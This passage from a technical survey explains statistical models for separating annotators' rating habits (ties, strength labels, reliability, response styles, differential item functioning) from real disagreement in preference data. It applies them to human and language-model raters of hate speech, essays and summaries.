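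Now suppose the rater clicks left instead of flipping a coin. The rater picks the right-hand response only when it would have won outright, so

P(left) = 1 − σ(−d − k_i) = σ(d + k_i).

That is the side-term formula with side_i = k_i. From forced choices alone, we can't distinguish a person who breaks every tie to the left from one with a constant bias toward the left, and we could only tell them apart by adding a tie button.

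#### Three models that include ties

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* builds the tie formula into reward modelling and proposes a correction for existing forced-choice data that restores the lost part of each difference during training. In its experiments, fine-tuning with the tie model beat fine-tuning with the Bradley-Terry model. However, language models supplied the tie labels because datasets with human ties were scarce, and the experiments used a single tie width throughout. They therefore give no evidence about how raters differ in habit or viewpoint.

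*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) lets the tie width vary between pairs of chatbots. To limit the number of parameters, it makes each pair's width the sum of a contribution from each chatbot. This suits a ranking of chatbots, but the model has no parameter for an individual annotator's tendency to choose ties.

The third model does vary by person. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *iSplit LBI*, give every rater their own tie width and their own score for every item. Each is a common value plus a personal deviation. They tried it on two sets of human comparisons:

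| | Which face is older? | Which university would you attend? |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 91 | 340 |
| Items | 25 | 261 |
| Answers | 9,589 | 11,012 |
| Answers predicted correctly, best shared model | 74% | 55% |
| Answers predicted correctly, personal model | 78% | 65% |

Most of the improvement on universities came from predicting when people would click "I can't decide". The average rater there gave only 32 answers, far too few to estimate personal scores for 261 universities accurately, but enough to estimate roughly how often someone declines to choose. Personal tie widths therefore plausibly account for much of the improvement, though the comparison changed both the scores and the tie widths at once. The button is also ambiguous, since people may click it when two universities seem equally attractive or when they have heard of neither.

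The model also flags "abnormal" raters. A single penalty covers a rater's deviations in both scores and tie width, so a flagged rater may have unusual preferences, use the tie button unusually, or both. The simulation couldn't show whether the model confuses the two, because it gave raters an unusual tie width only if they also had unusual preferences.

### Strength labels

Some forms ask how much better the preferred response is. Each extra label adds a threshold. With "much better" and "slightly better" on both sides of a tie,

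P(A is better, by any amount) = σ(d − k_i)

P(A is much better) = σ(d − m_i),

where m_i is larger than k_i, and the formulas for B have −d in place of d. A low m_i means that the rater uses the strong label readily. If the form forbids ties, k_i is zero.

A rater who often answers "much better" may have strong preferences or a low threshold for using the label. In forced choices, a rater with preference d = 2 and threshold m_i = 2 uses the label in 52 percent of answers to a pair, and so does a rater with d = 0.5 and m_i = 1.11. As with ties, the direction of the answers separates the two raters, because someone with stronger preferences should also be more consistent. The first rater picks A 88 percent of the time and the second only 62 percent.

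#### One annotator's "much" and another's "clearly"

These thresholds differed widely in *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), where seven people compared videos that six AI models had made from 50 prompts. The annotators didn't know which model had made each video, the software randomised which side each video appeared on, and the form offered three strengths of preference and no tie. An annotator with a background in visual art called the preferred video "much better" in 62.6 percent of 147 pairs, while one with a background in mathematics did so in 5.2 percent of 750 pairs.

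Those two didn't judge the same set, so some of the gap could come from the videos. Three annotators did judge all 750 pairs:

| Annotator | Much better | Clearly better | Slightly better | Average weight per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-author of the study | 56.5% | 25.9% | 17.6% | 2.39 |
| Mathematics background | 5.2% | 61.2% | 33.6% | 1.72 |
| Social science background | 37.5% | 21.6% | 40.9% | 1.97 |

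An elevenfold difference remains here on identical material. Inbasekar and colleagues attribute the mathematician's pattern to a preference for "clearly better" as the top label, and note that this person chose the same video as one of the experts 76 percent of the time, against an average of 66.9 percent between annotators. This agreement is evidence against carelessness, but weaker evidence about strength of feeling, because two people can rank videos alike and care about them to different degrees. The co-author judged every pair twice and agreed with their first choice 89.7 percent of the time, which could reflect firm preferences, a low threshold or both. Without the same repeats from the mathematician, we can't tell how much of the difference between the two annotators comes from each.

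The study's main ranking of video models uses only the direction of each vote, so how readily someone picks a strong label can't affect it. A second analysis weights votes by 3, 2 and 1, which produces the last column of the table. At those shares, the co-author's votes count 39 percent more than the mathematician's. Keeping only the strong labels would leave 424 votes from the co-author and 39 from the mathematician, a far greater imbalance. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* applies that kind of filter, training and testing its reward model on 291 clear preferences out of 821 judgments. The filter is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but it also gives more influence to people who readily choose "much".

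#### Evidence that the labels carry information

That filter was chosen because, when people in the study judged the same pairs again, they stuck to their "much better" choices more often than to their "slightly better" ones, though there were too few repeated pairs to rule out chance.

Khorasani and colleagues ran a larger test on HelpSteer3, in which several annotators judge each pair on a scale with three strengths in each direction. They hid one annotator's judgment, kept the cases in which all the others preferred the same response, and averaged the others' stated strengths. The hidden annotator agreed with the others 96.35 percent of the time when that average was low, and 100 percent of the time when it was medium or high. The difference between low and high was 3.6 points (95 percent interval 3.0 to 4.3), and a larger portion of the data gave a similar result.

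It is hard to believe that people judging independently would cast 3,929 votes without a single dissent. If the dataset's makers had removed judgments far from the rest, a lone dissenter could remain only where the others had said "slightly", and much the same pattern would appear whatever the labels meant. Even taken at face value, the test concerns the average label on a pair, so it doesn't show that one person's "much" equals another's. Khorasani and colleagues caution that it doesn't establish equal spacing between the labels either.

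#### Ranking strength within one annotator

If labels mean different things to different people, one can compare them only within a person. That is the idea of ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues' method for training reward models. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to give the stronger ones a larger difference in reward. Suppose an annotator called one preference clear and another slight, and the model gives the two preferred responses leads of g_1 and g_2. The method maximises

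[e^(g_1) / (e^(g_1) + e^(g_2) + 1)] × [e^(g_2) / (e^(g_2) + 1)].

The 1s represent a fixed lead of zero, which the leads of both preferences should exceed. With g_1 = 2 and g_2 = 1 the product is 0.49, and swapping the leads gives 0.22, so training favours making g_1 the larger lead. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. The result doesn't depend on where an annotator's thresholds are, but an annotator who always uses the same label provides no information about strength.

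Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of language-model answers, with four annotators per pair, and marked each preference as slight or clear. They trained each version 30 times and scored it on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models. Stated strength, ranked within each annotator, improved the score by 0.6 percentage points over the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Using the share of annotators who agreed on a pair to measure strength instead improved the score by 3.0 points.

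They attribute the small gain to noise in self-reported strength and to how few comparisons could be paired with one carrying a different label. Agreement between annotators, the better signal, has a drawback for anyone studying viewpoints. When a pair splits two equally passionate camps, agreement is low, so the method treats the preference as weak. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran simulations that used response times to indicate strength, and ranking within annotators clearly beat ranking everyone together. The simulated annotators differed in speed but shared one set of values, so the simulations didn't test whether the method separates habit from viewpoint.

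*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead estimates the thresholds together with the reward. It reports that this captures preference strength better than adding thresholds to a reward model that has already been trained. For data like the video study's, the thresholds would have to differ by rater. A rater who chooses "much better" 5 percent of the time needs to judge a few hundred pairs before their highest threshold can be estimated with reasonable certainty.

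### An offset and a slope for each clinician

Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, combined several of these ideas in a dataset on mental healthcare. Eight clinicians scored the five answer options of 57 questions about triage and documentation, each from 0 to 100, for a total of 657 annotations. The questions were ambiguous by design, and agreement ranged from slightly below chance to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers turned each clinician's scores into comparisons, dropped tied scores and fitted

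P(A preferred to B) = σ(offset_i + slope_i (q_A − q_B)).

The slope describes how sharply a clinician separates the options, like an inverse temperature. As elsewhere, a smaller preference scale can offset a larger slope.

The offset's role is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues hoped that the two terms would capture how clinicians treat ties and whether they accept few options or many. But comparing two scores from the same clinician already cancels out strictness, and the tied scores have been dropped. The offset also requires the two options to have a fixed order. With an offset of 0.5, a slope of 1 and a lead of 0.8 for A, the formula gives A a 79 percent chance of beating B and B a 43 percent chance of beating A. The two chances add up to 100 percent only if a rule set in advance, such as position on the screen, determines which option comes first, and the offset is then just a side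 term.

Strictness still affects the data because tied scores produce no comparisons. A clinician who scores one option 90 and the other four 0 contributes four comparisons, while a colleague who gives five different scores contributes ten. The strict clinician's view that four options are equally unacceptable is not recorded.

Lamparth and colleagues assume that most differences between the clinicians are legitimate, since some experts hold stricter criteria. That is reasonable for psychiatric triage, but they didn't test it. Yet the model gives each question one set of qualities for all clinicians. A clinician who consistently ranks the options differently from colleagues will therefore tend to get a small slope, which makes a different clinical judgment look like indecision.

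### Worker reliability

The last habit is answering at random, and most corrections for it estimate each worker's reliability along with the quality of the items. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use

P(A preferred to B) = σ(reliability_i × (q_A − q_B)),

with reliability between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means an ideal worker, 0 a random one and −1 an adversary who reverses every answer. The data determine only the product of reliability and quality, so the method fixes the spread of the qualities after each round of estimation.

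This formula assumes that an unreliable worker does better on easy pairs. Someone who clicks blindly on some pairs and judges the rest properly improves less on easy pairs than the formula predicts. Under the formula, a worker with a reliability of 0.5 is right 62 percent of the time when the difference is 1 and 88 percent when it is 4. A worker who pays attention to 53 percent of pairs and clicks blindly on the rest is also right 62 percent of the time at a difference of 1, but only 76 percent at 4. FactorBT, an earlier model that Shejole and colleagues include in their tests, describes this second kind of worker, who judges the items with some probability and otherwise responds to irrelevant features such as the side of the screen.

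The tests used two tasks with known answers. On 250,249 judgments of which of two faces was older, accuracy rose from 79.01 percent with plain Bradley-Terry to 79.21 percent with the reliability model. On 11,763 judgments of which passage was harder to read, it rose from 68.04 to 69.59 percent, though CrowdBT, an older reliability model, reached 70.02 percent. The gains are small, perhaps because the makers of the face data had already removed workers who failed easy test questions.

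The advantage grew when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, some answering at random, some always clicking one side and some reversing their answers. With spammers making up as much as 44 percent of workers, the models with a reliability term held up best and plain Bradley-Terry deteriorated badly. A reliability term can handle one-sided clickers without a side term because, when sides are randomised, these workers' answers are unrelated to quality, so their reliability falls to about zero.

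#### When a minority looks like an adversary

Ages and reading levels have right answers, so a worker who keeps reversing them is mistaken or malicious, but a rater who keeps reversing other people's preferences may just disagree with them. If all responses are equally good and raters differ only in position, the factor model's logit is u_i (v_A − v_B), where u_i is the rater's position and v is a response's leaning. The reliability model's logit, reliability_i × (q_A − q_B), is the same formula with reliability in place of position and quality in place of leaning.

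Suppose 60 raters are at u = 1 and 40 at u = −1, and response A leans one unit further right than B. A wins 55 percent of the time, so plain Bradley-Terry estimates a small difference of 0.19. The reliability model can fit the data perfectly by giving A a lead of 1 and treating the 60 as ideal workers and the 40 as adversaries. This correction is meant to protect the ranking from sabotage, but here it counts each minority vote for B as evidence for A.

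None of the published tests could have detected this, because the real tasks had correct answers and the artificial adversaries really were adversaries. BARP, another model in the same comparison, comes closer to the problem by adding a personal bias for or against items from a known group. This bias is the term u_i (v_A − v_B), with group membership as the leaning. BARP is designed to remove the term as prejudice, whereas a personalised system would keep the same mathematical term as taste.

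Much of the disagreement in preference data probably reflects taste. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs on which no annotator reported more than a slight preference. Three of the researchers examined samples of these disagreements and attributed over 75 percent to factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Errors in the responses played a part in 14 percent of the MultiPref cases and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 ones. The researchers inferred these causes from the texts without asking the annotators, so habits such as side bias could explain some of the disagreements. Which pairs were excluded also depends on how freely annotators use strong labels.

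A developer who wants a reliability term for preference data should therefore add a position and keep reliability from going below zero:

logit = reliability_i × [(q_A − q_B) + u_i (v_A − v_B)].

The model needs a position as well as the limit. With the limit alone, it would give the 40 dissenters a reliability of zero and ignore their votes instead of reversing them. With both, it can represent them as reliable people with different preferences.

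## Testing whether raters read particular content differently

Unlike a response style, differential item functioning (DIF) appears only on certain content. Two groups at the same latent level may rate answers about coding and cooking similarly but rate answers about religion differently. When an individual rater's severity changes with the kind of content, researchers call it differential rater functioning. The same tests can detect both effects but can't explain what causes them.

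### From matching to refitting

Suppose raters accept or reject responses, and group A is more lenient than group B. Group A will accept more jokes about priests even if it treats them like everything else, so a gap in raw acceptance rates is little evidence that the groups read those jokes differently. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) describes a simple remedy, matching people on their total score over the other items. Among raters who accepted 12 of 20 other responses, suppose 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B accept a particular joke. The odds of acceptance are 1.5 and 0.67, a gap of 0.81 logits between raters who were equally lenient on the other responses.

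A statistical model matches raters on their estimated leniency instead. We take the many-facet Rasch model and add a term for the rater's group g and the kind of content c:

log-odds of the higher category = q_j + b_i − τ_k + δ_gc.

If we set group B's terms to zero, δ_gc is group A's extra approval of that content relative to group B. To study one rater instead of a group, we define the term for that rater.

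The model also needs an anchor, a kind of content that both groups should read alike, for which the analyst fixes δ at zero. Without an anchor, we could add 1 to all of group A's content terms, subtract 1 from the leniency of everyone in the group, and predict the same ratings. With an anchor, the analyst can fit the model with and without the term for religion and check whether the term improves the fit by more than chance would explain. An analyst who tests 20 kinds of content at the 5 percent level will flag one on average, even if the groups read everything alike.

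The last step is to refit the model with a free term for the flagged content only. Suppose group A's log-odds exceed group B's by 0.5 on coding, 0.5 on cooking and 1.5 on religion. A model without content terms puts the leniency gap near the average, 0.83, so group A seems slightly hard on coding and cooking. Adding this term for religion lowers the leniency gap to 0.5, and group A no longer seems hard on the other two topics.

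Analysts who don't know the anchors in advance often repeat the flagging and refitting until the list of flagged items stops changing. Wallin and Huang warn that a stable list can still be wrong, because each round's anchors determine which items the next round flags. Ordinary confidence intervals also don't account for the anchors being chosen from the same data. Analysts could choose anchors using half the raters and estimate the gaps from the other half, which makes the intervals more reliable but doesn't correct for a bad anchor.

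DIF is uniform if the gap in log-odds is the same at every level and non-uniform if it changes. If we define the level as q_j + b_i, we can write the gap as δ + γ(q_j + b_i), where γ is zero for uniform DIF. A uniform gap of 0.8 logits raises an acceptance rate of 50 percent to 69 percent, but a rate of 95 percent only to 98. With δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.4, the groups agree at a level of −2 and differ by 1.6 logits at a level of 2, so they agree about poor answers on religion, but group A gives good ones more credit. If δ is zero, the gap has opposite signs above and below a level of 0, so a test for a uniform shift may find nothing.

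### How the anchor changes the answer

The three gaps in the example support different conclusions depending on the anchor.

| Anchor | DIF on coding | DIF on cooking | DIF on religion | Leniency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and cooking | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The mean of all three | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Religion | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |

All three rows predict the same ratings. The first describes a group that is unusually fond of answers about religion, and the last describes a very lenient group that is unusually hard on coding and cooking. The only thing that stays the same across the rows is that the gap on religion is 1 logit larger than the gaps on coding and cooking. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) explains that, for models of this kind, the data identify the difference between two items' DIF but not the DIF of either item.

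*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) shows the same thing with two groups of students who took a 13-item exam in back-to-back sessions. Changing the anchor shifted all of a group's item difficulties up or down by the same amount, but it strongly affected which items failed the invariance test.

A popular way to choose among the rows is to assume that DIF is rare and pick the one with the smallest total absolute DIF. This is equivalent to anchoring on the median gap, which is 0.5 here, so it selects the first row. The assumption fails when a group reads most of the content differently in the same direction. If the true DIF on five kinds of content is 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the median is 0.8, and the method gives a DIF of −0.8 for the two kinds that have none.

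Software can also make this choice without the analyst noticing. If leniency carries no penalty, an L2 penalty on the content terms anchors on the mean, so it would give the result in the middle row, where everything shows some DIF.

For preference data, the best anchors are responses that both groups have good reason to judge alike, such as the neutral responses and anchoring vignettes described earlier. Several anchors are better than one because a bad anchor will conflict with the good ones, while a bad anchor used alone shifts every other estimate without worsening the model's fit. When reasonable anchors lead to different conclusions, Wallin and Huang recommend reporting the differences instead of picking the best-fitting model.

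### Apparent DIF from positions and response styles

A model that omits raters' positions can report differential item functioning (DIF) when raters only differ in viewpoint. Suppose group A is 0.5 logits more lenient than group B, and raters' positions are u = 0.5 in group A and u = −0.5 in group B. If answers on coding and cooking have no leaning (v = 0) and answers on religion have a leaning of v = 1, the term u_i v_j adds 1 logit to the gap on religion. The gaps between the groups are again 0.5 logits for coding, 0.5 for cooking and 1.5 for religion.

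A fourth kind of content, answers about religion that lean −1, can separate the explanations. On these answers, the difference in position predicts a gap of −0.5, while DIF confined to religion predicts 0.5. If a gap follows the leaning across many topics, a difference in position describes it better than a separate DIF term for each topic, so it makes sense to estimate positions first and then look for DIF in the gaps they don't explain.

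Differences in scale use can also look like DIF. If group A doubles every difference, content that group B places at −1, 0 and 1 ends up at −2, 0 and 2 for group A, which looks like DIF on the best and worst content. *Mixture Random-Effect IRT Models for Controlling Extreme Response Style on Rating Scales* (Huang, 2016) presents a model that estimates response style and DIF together. The model multiplies the thresholds by a personal factor, which is below 1 for someone with an extreme response style. It also sorts people into ordinary, extreme and mild classes, and lets item difficulty differ between classes. Huang sets the average difficulty to zero within each class, which is the mean anchor from the table, so these DIF estimates also depend on the choice of anchor.

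When the relevant groups haven't been recorded, the analyst has to infer them from the ratings. To test for DIF, the analyst compares a model in which two classes of rater differ only in leniency with one in which some items work differently in each class. Finding two classes isn't enough. Wallin and Huang show that two classes who read every item alike but differ in leniency are equivalent to one population with an uneven spread of leniency.

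### Nine language models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol applied these methods to language models in *Rating the Raters*. They used a public collection of about 50,000 social media comments that some 11,000 people had rated for hate speech. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from whether it is respectful to whether it calls for mass killing. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same questions about one set of 70 comments with more than 200 human annotations each and another set of 5,990 comments with at least four human raters each.

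The researchers first used only the human ratings to estimate how hateful each comment was and how demanding each question was. They then held those values fixed while estimating the models' severity and their thresholds between answer categories. In this study, a severe rater has a high bar for calling something hateful and therefore flags few comments.

All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median human rater. The largest gap between models, 1.09 logits between GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, triples the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. In a wider comparison of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52).

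#### Questions and targets

A single severity for each model didn't describe its answers well. When Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question, 30 of the 90 terms were significant at the 10 percent level, where chance would produce nine or fewer. All nine models said yes to the overall question "Does this comment contain hate speech?" more readily than their other answers predicted. They were generally more reluctant than predicted to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

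These terms measure departures from each model's own overall severity, so high values on some questions go with low values on others. The models' threshold for "genocide", relative to their threshold for "hate speech", is higher than people's. Whether the models are too strict about one or too loose about the other depends on the anchor. A second analysis estimated a separate scale from the models' ratings and linked it to the human scale through the question about sentiment. The questions about respect, insult and attack had similar spacing on both scales, while those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. This suggests the difference lies in the most serious questions, because several milder ones agree with the anchor.

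The models' ratings also depended on which group a comment targeted. Of 126 terms, one for each combination of nine models and 14 target groups, 82 were significant. With nearly 6,000 comments, even small departures from the predictions can reach significance, so the pattern is more informative than the count. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally flagged less readily than predicted and the less capable ones more readily.

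The result for Muslims may mean that the models are especially sensitive to hostility towards Muslims, or that the human raters who set the scale underrated it. If the raters had placed those comments 0.3 logits too low, all nine models would appear 0.3 logits too sensitive to them. An error in the human ratings can't explain the split between models over comments about Black people, because it would shift every model in the same direction.

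#### Order and answer categories

Changing the order of the questions gives a clearer sign of habit, because the comments stay the same. With the question about genocide first, most models flagged less readily. The change was significant for four models, the least capable of the nine by the study's index. The odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 and 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B. The larger drop would turn a 50 percent chance of choosing that answer into 35 percent. The reversed form also dropped an example from the question about dehumanisation, so the wording may have contributed a little.

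The models' thresholds were out of order on the five-point scales for the most serious questions, which covered dehumanisation, violence and genocide, so some middle categories were never the most likely answer. The models still agreed well with one another about violence, scoring 0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but raters can agree closely because they all avoid the same categories. The violence question may not need five categories, since a comment either calls for violence or it doesn't. Human raters had also struggled with the genocide scale, and the makers of the dataset had already reduced it to two categories.

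### Essays and summaries

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 language models on 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The average scores of the harshest and most generous models differed by 219 points. Yet each model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant shift in scores doesn't change correlation, so correlation can hide differences in severity, just as agreement among the hate-speech raters hid their disordered thresholds.

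Eleven of the 12 models scored the essays below the human reference, whereas models gave higher ratings than people on hate speech. A high number is bad on the hate-speech scale and good on the essay scale, so a tendency to find fault would explain both results, but a habit of giving high or low numbers would not. The two models on both panels give mixed support for this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged more hate than the median person and scored the essays 147 points below the human reference. Llama 3.3 70B flagged hate most readily of all but scored the essays 30 points above the reference, which looks more like a tendency to give high numbers. On English essays, however, it scored well below the human raters.

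The gap between model and human essay scores also varies with the level of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, models averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Some of this is due to chance, because the essays with the lowest human scores include many that a person happened to mark too low, and any independent judge will tend to score those higher. Sunkavalli checked for this with English essays that two trained people had scored, sorting the essays by the first person's scores and comparing the models with the second person's. The models still compressed the scale on two of the four sets of essays, but they didn't on another, and the pattern reversed on the last. Compression is a response style if it occurs across all content, but non-uniform DIF if it occurs with only some kinds of essay.

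Five of 11 models changed severity enough between the Portuguese and English essays for Sunkavalli to flag them. The changes ranged from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores. The two collections differ in language, genre and scoring rules, so the changes can't be attributed to content alone. Replacing five separate criteria with a single overall score shifted severity by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations on the same Portuguese essays. The scoring format can therefore affect severity as much as the content does. Updating a model can also change its severity. One update to Claude Sonnet, for example, lowered its scores by 133 points.

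*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* looked at unpredictability instead of severity. It compared 17 small open-weight language models with eight people who had rated 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. For each summary and criterion, it measured how far the ratings fell from what the Rasch model predicted. The rank correlation between the language models' estimates and the human estimates was 0.37 for summary quality and 0.09 for unpredictability. Using only the larger language models and the three expert raters raised the correlation for quality to 0.69 but left the one for unpredictability at 0.09.

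The criterion made a large difference here, as the question did for hate speech. The study counted a case as hard if its ratings were less predictable than the median for that group of judges. Consistency was hard in 75 percent of cases for the models and 51 percent for people. Coherence was hard in 35 percent of cases for the models and 57 percent for people. Judging consistency requires checking claims against the article, which may be more difficult for small models. These figures don't show which group gave higher scores, because they ignore the direction of each error and the study fitted a separate scale to each group.

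### Annotators judging speech about their own group

Before the work on language models, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used the same hate-speech data to study its annotators in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*. They estimated each annotator's severity twice, once from comments targeting Black people and once from comments targeting white people. Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels out the annotator's general severity and shows which set of comments the annotator flags more readily.

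Among 4,276 Black and white annotators who had rated both kinds, the median Black annotator's odds of giving a more hateful rating were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black. For the median white annotator, the figure was 0.97. White annotators were the majority, and a scale centred on the average annotator will put the largest group near 1 whatever its views, so 0.97 doesn't show that they were neutral.

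The gap also varied with annotators' politics, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not significantly with income or education. In a separate model covering eight racial groups, most groups rated comments about themselves as more hateful than expected, and the effect was significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators. Individual annotators' personal terms were much less certain, and most weren't significant, which is unsurprising because annotators had rated at most about six of these comments each on average. The data can therefore support conclusions about groups but are a poor basis for correcting one person's ratings.

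Sachdeva and colleagues call these differences "sensitivities" because "bias" would imply that one group departs from a correct rating. A new study could copy the design of *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), which recruited separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who belonged to neither group. This keeps African American and LGBTQ raters out of the comparison group.

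### A different understanding or a different value

A gap that remains after the choice of anchor and the check for response styles can still have two different causes. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that annotators' patterns of answers to questions about hate speech differed by age and personality, but notes that these patterns don't directly show how people's beliefs about hate speech differ.

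Suppose one group of raters gives low helpfulness ratings to responses that refuse to state a drug dose. Its members may take "helpful" to mean "answers what I asked" while the other group takes it to mean "good for the person asking", in which case the two groups are rating different qualities. Or both groups may understand the word the same way, but one cares more about people's freedom to decide for themselves, in which case the gap in ratings reflects a real preference.

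The size and stability of a gap in ratings don't show whether raters read the content differently or weigh it differently. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), each language model judged safety fairly consistently, but the models disagreed substantially with one another. The study concludes that they have no shared definition of safety, but models that shared a definition and weighed harms differently could produce the same pattern. More informative tests change the question or the content in ways that would affect the ratings under only one of these explanations.

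| Evidence | If the group understands "helpful" differently | If the group values freedom of choice more |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews in which raters restate the question and explain their scores | The groups restate it differently | The groups restate it alike and give different reasons |
| A clearer definition of "helpful" | The gap shrinks | The gap remains |
| Other items about freedom of choice that don't use the word "helpful" | No gap | A similar gap |

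Interviews are the best place to start because they can reveal unexpected misunderstandings. But they reach few raters, who may invent reasons for their ratings afterwards. Rewording the criterion gives stronger evidence if the developer randomly assigns the old and new wording within each group. If the gap between groups is 1 logit with the old wording and 0.2 with the new, most of it came from the wording. The new wording must not tell raters to set their values aside. For example, an instruction to judge only whether the answer is complete, even if the information is dangerous, would close the gap whether it came from different readings or different values.

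Items that test the same value guard against that mistake. The developer could show raters two answers about mountaineering or an unusual diet, one that respects the person's choice and one that discourages it, and ask which the assistant should give. If the group that disliked the refusals also prefers the answers that respect the person's choice, a misreading of "helpful" can't be the reason. These items need their own anchors, since the group may prefer direct answers on any subject.

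Attitudes measured separately can also help test whether raters read particular content differently. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) asked annotators how warm and competent they considered various social groups, and compared the answers with their labels. Annotators applied the hate-speech label about 2 percent more often for each additional point of perceived competence. This link suggests that beliefs about the groups affect the labels, but it is too weak to explain a large gap.

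The evidence suggests that the language models that rated hate speech interpreted the questions differently from people. One comment described violence against disabled people. About 88 percent of both people and models rated it as violent, but 75 percent of the people and only one model in nine rated it as calling for mass killing. If the models gave less weight to harm to the victims, we would expect them to be less likely to label violence and hate speech as well, and they weren't. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the most serious questions more literally and apply the general label "hate speech" more broadly, perhaps because of safety training. If so, people may have departed from the wording and used the genocide question to express how hateful they found the comment.

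Rewording is easy to test with language models. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring instructions, the models' order from most to least severe hardly changed for the Portuguese essays (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably for the English ones (0.56). Part of the seemingly lasting difference in severity between judges of the English essays was therefore a reaction to how the instructions were worded.

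For people, the answer may differ from comment to comment. Sachdeva and colleagues note that annotators outside a group may mistake reclaimed slurs, which members use among themselves in a friendly way, for hate speech. That would make outsiders flag more, but overall, members flag more. An average gap can therefore hide misunderstandings that partly offset a real difference in how seriously people take an insult.

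How to handle content that groups rate differently depends on why their ratings differ. If the groups understood a question differently, the developer should rewrite it and collect new ratings, because no correction can recover answers to a question that some raters never considered. If the groups hold different values, the model should keep a separate term for the group or a position for each rater. Deleting the disputed responses would make the remaining ratings easier to compare, but it would also remove the subject the groups disagree about.

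## Checking whether a correction removed style or disagreement

A correction usually makes raters agree more, but so would deleting a minority's opinions. Higher agreement therefore doesn't show that a correction worked, and neither does a better fit to the same data. A developer needs tests that distinguish removing a style from removing disagreement. The easiest to run use simulated raters. The others need judgments on a second topic, repeated measurements or facts from outside the ratings.

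### Planting styles and positions in simulated data

In a recovery test, the developer invents raters with known styles and positions, generates their answers, runs the correction and compares the estimates with the true values. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* notes that this leaves no doubt about who answered in which way, but that critics can object to the idealised answer patterns. Taking some of the simulation's numbers from real data makes the patterns more realistic. *Detecting non-content-based response styles in survey data* based its simulated answers to an extraversion questionnaire on those of 203,090 American adults.

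One simulated dataset isn't enough, because a correction can pass when there is a style to find and fail when there isn't.

| Planted in the data | Correct result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Styles only | Accurate styles, no spread in positions | Raters with an extreme style get positions far from the centre |
| Viewpoints only | No styles, positions as far apart as planted | The model reports styles, and the camps move closer together |
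| Both, unrelated | No correlation between style and position | A correlation appears |
| Both, correlated | The planted correlation | The correlation shrinks, grows or changes sign |

The second row matters most for preference data. The severity correction in the earlier two-camp example would fail here because it gave the camps different leniencies, although neither had a rating habit.

The mimicry effect in response trees is a failure of this kind. Merhof and colleagues produced it with simulated answers that depended only on the trait. They reason that the false style should correlate positively with the trait when answers cluster at the top of the scale and negatively when they cluster at the bottom. They warn that researchers could easily explain such a correlation after the fact, for example by supposing that extraverts pick end categories because they are self-confident.

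A correction can also detect a real style but remove some of what the attitudes share along with it. *Detection and Correction of Likert Scale Multiplicative Response-Style Bias* (Oldenburg, 2024) multiplied each simulated person's answers by a personal factor between 0.5 and 1.5, then estimated the correlations between four attitudes. The typical error was 0.31 with plain totals and 0.22 to 0.28 with the correction. Plain totals tended to overestimate the correlations, while the corrected estimates tended to be too low because the model attributed too much of what the attitudes shared to style.

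Wetzel, Böhnke and Rose used simulations to compare mixture models, multidimensional models and regression residuals. In the simplest method, regression residuals, the analyst predicts each person's trait score from a count of their extreme answers and keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If trait and count have a correlation of 0.5, this removes 25 percent of the variance in the trait scores. That is correct if response style caused the whole correlation, but if the correlation exists because people with more of the trait have stronger opinions, all of the removed variance reflected real differences in the trait.

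### Why the correlation between style and opinion matters

Plieninger (2016), in *Mountain or Molehill*, simulated questionnaires affected by acquiescence and extreme responding to measure how much these styles distort results. The bias could be substantial when a style was correlated with the attribute being measured. Otherwise it was generally very small, especially for extreme responding and when reversed items limited the effect of acquiescence.

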